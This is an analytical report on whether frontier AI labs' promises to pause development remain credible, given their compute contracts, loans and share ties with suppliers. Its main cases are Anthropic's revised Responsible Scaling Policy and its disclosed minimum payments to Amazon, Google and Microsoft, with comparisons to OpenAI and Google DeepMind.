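# Financial ties between AI labs and their suppliers, and whether promises to pause can be believed

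## What a promise to pause is, and how supply contracts could weaken it

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the xAI unit of SpaceX. These labs need compute, which consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Most labs get much of their compute from a small group of larger companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. Companies in this group have also lent money to labs, bought their shares and guaranteed leases on data centres, and some sell their own AI models.

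Several labs have promised in published safety policies to halt or delay development under certain dangerous conditions. A lab that stopped could lose sales while its suppliers still expected payment, so the financial ties between labs and suppliers may make such a promise harder to keep. Some of the evidence on whether they do is in contracts that outsiders could not read until Anthropic filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026.

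### A supplier that is also a lender and a shareholder

Amazon rents chips and cloud capacity to Anthropic, which has committed to spend more than $100 billion on them over a decade, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Amazon is also a creditor and part-owner of Anthropic. By April 2026 its holding was worth about $74 billion on paper, with $42.2 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $32 billion in nonvoting preferred stock. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a further credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of compute. If Anthropic stopped training stronger models, Amazon would have to consider its orders, its loans and the value of its shares, which might favor different responses.

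Such arrangements are common. When Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a three-way partnership in November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said, "We are increasingly going to be customers of each other." Goldman (2025), in *The ‘loopification’ of AI is making me dizzy*, called this kind of loop the industry's dominant business model. Investors speak of circular deals, in which money flows back and forth between the same companies, and worry that a chip maker could use its stake in a customer to push it to buy chips it doesn't need. Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* judged that the deals were still at arm's length. That may reassure investors, but a lab that pays a fair price for chips it wants can still be badly placed to pause.

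### Why labs buy compute years ahead

A data centre needs a site, chips and a power connection before it can operate, so a lab that waits until it needs the capacity will be too late. The compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to figures cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 it had already contracted, how much was under construction, and what would happen financially if the projects were late.

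Suppliers have their own reason to want long contracts. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) studied firms that make an investment worth much more with one customer than with any other. That customer can then go back on the deal and press for a lower price, because the firm has no equally good alternative. The remedies they named were a contract or a merger. A company that builds a data centre around one lab's needs is in much the same position, though it is less exposed if other customers would readily take the chips.

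### Pause, slowdown and withdrawal

How much a lab gives up depends on what it stops. Training builds a new model, while inference runs a finished model for users. A *pause* halts the training of a more capable model and leaves existing models on sale. A *slowdown* limits how fast a lab makes its models more capable, for instance by capping the risk of catastrophe it may take each month. A *withdrawal* takes a finished model out of use or keeps it from release. A withdrawal can cut revenue at once, while a pause may not cut it for some months, until customers start to leave for a rival's newer model.

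A pause also frees chips. In the scenario Gan simulates, a lab running at full speed puts half its compute into research on stronger models, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. If the lab pauses, it can use the freed half to serve customers, and if it was short of capacity, it might then sell more than before. It can instead use that half for safety research, which brings in no money but makes better use of the pause.

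Under more drastic plans, customers lose more of the value of the lab's services, and they lose it early. In one of Gan's policies, the lab first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops its models late, and serves no one until development is complete. Customers lose all the value of its services in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over the full five. A lab with bills due in those first two years could hardly follow such a plan without outside money.

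A pause and a withdrawal also reduce different risks. Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating the risk of having a given model in use, which grows every month, from the risk of taking the next step up in capability. A pause removes the risk of the next step while it lasts, but only a withdrawal would reduce the risk from models already in use.

### When a promise is credible

A commitment is credible when its maker will still have the reason and the means to keep it once doing so requires a sacrifice. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but hopes to get it for $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he merely says he will go no higher, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is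 more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this.

Schelling noted that the seller can try to get around the bet by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A contractual penalty is therefore weak if the party owed the money is willing to waive it. Reputation can also hold someone to a promise, but only if outsiders can see both the promise and whether it was kept. To verify a complete pause in research, someone would have to check that no compute is being used to train or improve models, which is hard to do from outside a company.

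Schelling also pointed out that a company's "right" to be sued is really a power to make promises, since few people would do business with a firm they could not take to court. A lab's promise to pay a supplier has this backing because the supplier can sue over an unpaid bill, but the lab's safety policy is largely a document the lab can rewrite. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that labs revise their commitments unilaterally, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers lacked clear, binding commitments to halt.

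Someone who makes a sincere promise may no longer want to keep it when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, and says it will put up no dams. But people know that once the houses exist, the government's best option will be to protect them. So they build, and the government puts up the dams. Each decision is the best available at the time, but the result is worse than if the government had been bound from the start to build no dams.

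A lab's promise to pause can fail in the same way. Making the promise may immediately win the lab recruits, customers and goodwill among lawmakers. When the pause falls due, the lab already has those benefits, and keeping the promise would mostly hurt it. Suppliers are like the people on the flood plain. If they doubt that the lab will ever stop, they keep building for it, which leaves the lab with more capacity to pay for when the pause is due.

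One remedy is what the economist Oliver Williamson called a hostage, something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks its word. He argued in *Credible Commitments* (1983) that businesses use hostages to support trade, and he set out the model again in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In a version of the model with invented numbers, a lab orders a batch of compute that is equally likely to turn out to be worth any amount from $0 to $100. The supplier spends $10 in advance on equipment useless to anyone else, and another $30 if the lab takes delivery.

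If the lab can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, because the lab will cancel half the time. If the lab forfeits $10 whenever it cancels, the supplier breaks even at $40. The lab's average gain rises from $12.50 to $14.50, and it now takes delivery whenever the batch is worth more than $30. The hostage therefore lowers the lab's price, but also leads the lab to go ahead in some cases where it would otherwise have cancelled.

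This kind of hostage secures a promise to *buy*. To secure a promise to pause, a lab would have to stake something it would lose if it didn't pause. Williamson also warned that a supplier might contrive a breach or invoke a technicality to keep what the buyer had staked. One sceptical reader, in notes on Williamson's article, rejects the whole argument, reasoning that the holder will keep or return a hostage, whichever benefits it at the time. This objection is weaker where a court or a reputation constrains the holder.

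### A test for keeping the promise

These ideas fit into a simple test. A lab keeps its promise to pause when

**D + R ≥ V + K**

D is the harm that the pause averts, as the lab's leaders value it. R is how much they would suffer for breaking the promise, through lost trust, departing staff or legal trouble. V is the operating profit the lab loses by pausing, which is its lost revenue minus any costs it actually avoids. K is the payments the lab triggers and the rights it forfeits under its contracts by pausing. Each is measured as of the day the pause falls due.

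The lab's cash plus its revenue during the pause must also cover the bills due in that time. Anthropic's case shows why this is a separate requirement. Its compute bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Many compute contracts are take-or-pay commitments, under which the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses what it bought. It is tempting to count that sum as a cost of pausing. Take a lab that considers a pause of one year, with invented figures in billions of dollars:

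| | Lab carries on | Lab pauses | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Take-or-pay compute bill | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Other costs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Operating profit | 4 | −2 | 6 |

The lab owes the $20 billion whether or not it pauses, so the bill does not affect V, which is 6. If the bill were 25, profit would be 5 lower in each column and V would still be 6. The bill is not part of K either, because pausing does not trigger it. But it does affect whether the lab can get through the year. With 5 in the bank, the lab has 29 to spend if it pauses. That covers total costs of 26, but not the 31 it would face if the bill were 25. If it carried on, it would have 35 and could pay in either case.

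A lab that rented its chips by the month could return some during a pause and save the rent, so its V would be smaller. A lab that signs a take-or-pay contract gives up that saving because it must pay whether or not it uses the chips.

By contrast, money and rights that depend on growth can lead a lab to break a promise it would otherwise have kept. Suppose an investor will put in a further $10 billion once a new data centre is running, on terms worth $2 billion more to the lab than any it could get elsewhere. The lab also holds rights to buy its supplier's shares cheaply, worth $3 billion, which lapse if it misses its purchase targets. If pausing means losing both the better terms and the share rights, K is 5. With D at 5 and R at 3, the lab would have kept its promise without the two deals (8 against 6) but breaks it with them (8 against 11). K excludes the $10 billion itself because the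 lab would have handed over shares or taken on debt in exchange. However, losing that cash reduces the lab's ability to pay by the full $10 billion.

The ties between labs and suppliers take several forms, and they enter the test at different points.

| Tie | What it is | What a pause does |
|---|---|---|
| Take-or-pay commitment | A contract under which the buyer owes a minimum sum whether or not it uses what it bought | Leaves the bill unchanged, with perhaps less revenue to pay it |
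| Milestone financing | Investment or credit that arrives only when the lab or its supplier reaches a set amount of capacity or revenue | May stop the money: lost favourable terms go into K, and the lab has less cash |
| Warrant | A right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, here often one cent | May prevent the lab from earning the right, which goes into K |
| Guarantee | A third party's promise to pay if a tenant, borrower or customer does not | May shift the loss to the guarantor, who may then claim it back |
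| Cross-ownership | A company's stake in its own competitor | Gives the competitor a share of the lab's losses |
| Common ownership | One investor's stakes in several companies that compete | Lets the investor recover from one lab part of what it loses on another |

Outsiders can rarely work out the value of K. The contracts filed with Anthropic's share offering tie suppliers' loans and investments to chips delivered and revenue earned, but the published copies redact the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on and the capacity units that Amazon's depends on, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

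### Four questions for each contract

The test leads to four questions that one can put to any of these deals.

1. **What does the lab still owe if it pauses?** Minimum payments, rent and interest determine how much cash it needs and how long it can hold out.
2. **What does it forfeit?** Only losses that the pause itself causes belong here, such as a missed investment or a warrant that lapses.
3. **Who can act against it?** A supplier may be able to sue, stop deliveries, call in a loan or vote its shares. The last of these is often weaker than it sounds. The business partners that invested in Anthropic hold mainly nonvoting stock, while a trust without a financial stake elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
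4. **What do rivals gain?** Customers who leave for a rival add to V. A rival that builds the same dangerous system anyway also shrinks D, because the pause then averts less harm. For this reason a lab may prefer a *conditional commitment*, a promise to pause that holds only in stated circumstances, for instance if rivals hold back too.

Ties to suppliers can also make a pause easier, so it is an open question whether they make a promise to pause less believable. A supplier that owns part of a lab stands to lose its investment if the lab goes bankrupt, so it has more reason than an ordinary creditor to postpone a bill. Credit from suppliers can also reduce the cash a lab has to pay out. Rijo reports that Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent, with the interest added to the debt instead of falling due each quarter.

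A lab that keeps receiving chips during a pause can also make up lost time with a smaller share of its compute. In Gan's scenario a lab's compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can repeat its original development path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. But Gan's model takes this growth as given. Where milestone financing pays for the growth, it continues only if the paused lab can still reach the milestones. The lab could still take delivery of new chips and use them to serve customers, but a revenue target would be harder to hit with an ageing model.

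## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised about stopping

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be and listed the safeguards each level needed. Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, in a passage PC Gamer quoted after the company had dropped the pledge. Anthropic would also stop deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

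The pledge always had exceptions. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Under a later text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needs stronger safeguards than the company has ready, it must first "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" rather than halt immediately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

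That commitment ended on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include logging critical development work and publishing regular Risk Reports. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For example, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that not even its own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

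Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

### When Anthropic says it will delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains only part of the promise to pause, in an appendix, and that part depends on competitors. The appendix concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

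Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or will imminently have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though it may resume sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If competitors also have such models or soon will, Anthropic promises to delay only when it has strong evidence that *all* of them can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. It will then delay until, as far as it can tell, its own safety is at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

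These promises don't cover a case that seems quite likely. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are within months of each other, and one of the competitors can't show that its models are safe. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in this case, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe. The promises also don't apply if Anthropic lacks good evidence about its competitors, whose internal work it can't inspect.

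The promise to delay when in the lead is easier to believe than the 2023 pledge because a lab would lose less by keeping it. In the test set out earlier, a lab keeps its promise when D + R ≥ V + K. If a lab far ahead of its rivals paused, V would be lower because it would lose few customers to them, and D would be higher because the pause would avert more harm. But the pause can last only as long as the lead. A lab that is eight months ahead and needs a year of safety work could resume development before finishing that work.

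In April 2026 Anthropic added wording to make clear that it can also pause when the appendix doesn't require it to. It used this freedom on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also revealed a delay in training. But the wording only allows Anthropic to pause and doesn't commit it to doing so, so Anthropic would break no promise by resuming.

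### Who decides whether the threshold has arrived

Anthropic treats the threshold for automated research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also treats the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If progress normally multiplies a model's effective compute by 9 each year, a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

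Anthropic has adjusted this definition twice since February. In July it narrowed the definition so that the threshold would not count as met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the change, had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic's private figures implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

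On 10 November, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold," so if it had redefined the trigger to avoid it, that didn't work for long. Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that a day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. A duty to delay would therefore depend on whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model and on how close its competitors are. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

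Outsiders have little evidence to check this against. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The same secrecy undermines the appendix, because if every lab hides its best evidence from rivals, no lab can get the strong evidence about rivals that would oblige it to delay.

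Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that rivals pose the same risks anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, must also approve the Risk Report. This gives them a say when Anthropic would be most tempted to continue, but the policy does not require training to stop if they refuse.

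The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic's example is a deployment partnership. A contract to buy compute could pass this review even if it made a pause far more expensive, because it would not stop Anthropic from doing anything the policy requires.

Anthropic can easily change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

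### Why Anthropic changed the promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it was giving up the pledge in anticipation of the problem.

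Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the policy at Anthropic, has defended the change on other grounds. He argues that a large voluntary pause was never a main aim of such policies. The hope, he says, was that companies would try out rules that governments could later adopt, and Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its own. A good deal of evidence supports this account. The 2023 and 2024 texts contained exceptions, Anthropic logged its revisions publicly, and GovAI credits such frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union. In a 2024 essay, Karnofsky had already warned that responsible companies might keep such commitments while irresponsible ones rushed ahead.

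But the same essay described companies as promising to delay development if they needed to. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that its earlier policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same," which is a stronger commitment than the old text and its footnote made. People who thought the pledge meant pausing even if other developers did not had read it much as Anthropic later did.

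Karnofsky's argument fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it is a poor basis for trusting the next promise, since Anthropic can revise version 3.4 just as freely. The company had also already benefited somewhat from its reputation for caution. Amodei (2026), its chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for one responsible practice or another. Those recruits could leave if they felt misled, which is one of the few penalties the company would face for dropping such a practice.

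Critics complain that Anthropic may now release a potentially unsafe model if someone else has done so first. The concern is greater if other labs adopt the same rule. If every lab delays only when it has strong evidence that all the others are safe, they may all be careful, or none may be willing to be careful first. Such rules work best when labs can observe each other's safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have promised

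Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign that AI has reached the Critical level at improving itself is that it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so OpenAI's is probably further away.

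OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It must first confirm this, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's appendix doesn't include this last requirement for the case where a competitor is careless.

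In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI pledged to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival shared its values and would work out the details case by case, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

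Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. In it, the company said it would pause deployment or development, or add other protections, if a model neared a dangerous level of capability before safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. According to Semafor, Google DeepMind's chief executive has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

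| Promise | Trigger | Condition about rivals | Who decides | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic lacks | None, apart from exceptions for emergencies and reckless rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Reputation |
| Anthropic 3.4, when in the lead | A highly capable model exists or is imminent | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Same | Reputation, and a yearly outside review of procedure |
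| Anthropic 3.4, when rivals are close | Anthropic's safeguards are weaker than its rivals' | Strong evidence that all these rivals have contained the risk | Same | Same |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A model reaches Critical capability before OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but not to a rival's level | OpenAI's leadership, whom the board can overrule | Reputation, and an agreement with two state attorneys general |
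| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Another project is close to artificial general intelligence | The other project shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety | OpenAI | Reputation |
| Google DeepMind framework, 2024 and 2025 | A model nears a dangerous capability before safeguards are ready | Adoption may depend on other developers | Google's internal councils | Reputation |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these promises some legal backing. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer violates the safety framework it has published under the law. But Anthropic meets its SB 53 duties through separate documents, so violating its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law. The maximum penalty is also very small compared with the revenue a lab could lose by stopping.

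### Who could order a pause

At Anthropic, the chief executive or the board could order a pause, and the board could replace a chief executive who refused. The Trust can remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but its trustees can't run the company themselves. If they wanted a pause and management did not, they would have to act through those directors.

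The seven co-founders control most other votes through a company they own, which holds a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the voting power on matters put to stockholders generally. Public shareholders therefore couldn't force an end to a pause that the founders supported. Neither could the suppliers that own part of Anthropic, because their Anthropic shares mostly carry no vote.

A pause that the founders opposed would be less secure. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the Trust's directors ordered a pause against the founders' wishes, the outcome might therefore depend on the employees, many of whom would have the value of their own shares at stake. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust, according to a June report in Fortune (2026).

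Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. It chose this form and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to commit itself to safety while making profits for investors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This form gives the directors a good legal defence if shareholders object to a costly pause. But the directors have no clear duty to pause, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue over how they weigh these interests.

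OpenAI also has a for-profit public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors. The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safety measures up to and including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. This power is part of the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. It clearly covers release, but it is less clear how far it would extend to training.

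This promise is stronger than a policy OpenAI could rewrite by itself, because outside officials can object if the company ignores its committee. But those officials can also agree to change the promise. One critic told Fortune it would be no surprise if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement when its structure got in the way of a stock market listing. The bet made by Schelling's house buyer had the same weakness, since the seller could persuade the third party to cancel it.

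### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called on developers to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. The prospectus that Anthropic filed the following month was more guarded. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will adopt the rest of Amodei's plan only as part of an industry-wide effort. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down both the danger and how much it would pay for safety.

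According to the same analysis, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Automated AI research is therefore both the company's commercial goal and what would trigger its promised delay. A pause at that point would interrupt the work that Anthropic expects to keep it competitive.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and cautioned that it could lose sight of parts of its own operations as its models took over more of the work. The company also warned that it might not recognise a major acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, according to Zinner, it added that this had already occurred. A promise to delay at a threshold is weaker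 if the company notices the threshold late.

That autumn, Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At the end of November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Such a pause would not be conditional on what rivals did, but it would depend entirely on the judgment of the company's leaders.

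### Whether money caused the 2026 change

The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a pattern of money coming first and weaker promises following. At first glance, the dates fit. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia that combined investment with a large purchase of compute. On 12 February 2026 it announced that it had raised $30 billion, and 12 days later it dropped its pledge to pause. On 1 June it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, and in a report published three days later it said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did so too.

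But Anthropic made the original pledge on 19 September 2023, and Amazon announced an investment of up to $4 billion six days later. If the timing of a deal showed that money had weakened the policy in 2026, it would also show that money had produced the strong policy in 2023. Anthropic has raised money and bought compute so often that almost any change to its policy would fall close to a deal.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, which is much less demanding than a pause. But the company rewrote its promises two weeks later, as the more demanding ones were getting closer to applying. This is the pattern Kydland and Prescott described, in which a promise becomes less attractive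 to keep as the time to act on it nears. Fear of rivals and fear of lost income could both explain the timing, because each would have grown as that time approached.

The wording of the new policy also doesn't show whether money or safety motivated the change. Anthropic kept its promise to pause when it is far ahead but dropped it for a close race. A company worried about money would do this because pausing in a close race loses customers. A company worried only about safety might do the same, because pausing prevents less harm if a rival builds the same system anyway.

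The conditional offer in June slightly supports Anthropic's explanation. In a joint pause, rivals would not take Anthropic's customers with newer models, but its compute bills would continue and it might miss investments that depend on growth. A company that mainly feared those bills would therefore have reason to avoid even a joint pause. But the offer carried little risk, since nobody expected every competitor to accept it soon.

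Around the time it dropped the pledge, Anthropic gave up some income on principle. It refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance, and in February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them, as Nolan recounts. The Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, far less than Anthropic might lose by halting training, so the refusal shows that the company was willing to accept a modest loss.

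By the autumn, Anthropic could hardly have said that it lacked the cash for a short pause. Mowshowitz puts its cash on hand at $131 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which means costs of about $17.5 billion. At that rate, its cash would cover more than seven quarters of costs without any revenue, though the real figure would be lower because its compute commitments are set to grow. When Anthropic paused a release in November, its shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), but a day's trading can't show how investors would react to a long halt in training.

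Competition is more likely than supplier funding to be the main cause of Anthropic's change, because labs with very different finances reached similar positions. Google is the best comparison because it did not need a supplier's money. It designs its own AI chips, pays for its data centres largely from its other businesses, and is itself a supplier to Anthropic and an investor in it. Yet it made its safety measures depend on other developers a year before Anthropic did. OpenAI, which relies heavily on outside finance, added its clause on rivals two months after Google. Competition is partly about money too, since a lab that falls behind loses sales, but that pressure would have pushed Anthropic toward a weaker promise even if no supplier had ever lent to it or bought its shares.

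## Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's supply contracts help determine what any future pause would cost, even if supplier funding did not cause the company to weaken its promise. By November 2026 it had signed purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion, mostly for compute. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. These figures are reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which took them from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November.

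Almost a third of this is minimum spending that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the terms as they stood on 2 November.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Grounds on which Anthropic can cancel |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | A serious breach that Google fails to fix |
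| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | A serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion | A serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or, block by block, capacity it has not delivered |

The Google and Amazon contracts require Anthropic to make up any shortfall below the minimum with a payment called a *true-up*. If Anthropic bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would owe another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. A six-month dip in purchases might cost nothing if the true-up is calculated over the whole contract, because Anthropic could catch up later. It would cost more if the true-up is calculated every year.

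Anthropic can cancel only if the supplier has done something wrong, so it can't cancel on the grounds that training a stronger model would be dangerous.

### When the payments start

Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver working capacity. This gives it some protection, because if a data centre opens late, Anthropic's payments for it also start late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule.

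Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs over the next year are largely fixed. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares the company to an airline leasing aircraft, which starts paying when the planes arrive, however many seats it fills. If Anthropic decided today to pause for six months, it would already have committed to most of its costs for the pause and for the six months after it.

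The longer-term payments also grow, from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, according to the filing's table of obligations as reported in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The table leaves out leases that have not yet begun.

### Why the published totals differ

In late October, news reports put Anthropic's commitments at between $475 billion and $800 billion. The first version of the filing left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and differed on what to include. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave one of the lower totals. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases.

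Part of the disagreement comes from mixing minimums with maximums. Kahn's article attributes $389.9 billion to four suppliers. That figure is the sum of the three cloud minimums as of October and the full $120.5 billion of a SpaceX contract that either side can end early. Another $161 billion is for equipment leases from Broadcom.

Anthropic filed its own total of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total is for deals that someone can still terminate or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance. Without those deals, the earlier total is about $682 billion. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due by September 2027, so dropping these deals would not save Anthropic much in the first year of a pause.

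The total leaves out some spending. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further Google chips between 2028 and 2031, depending on how many arrive and at what price.

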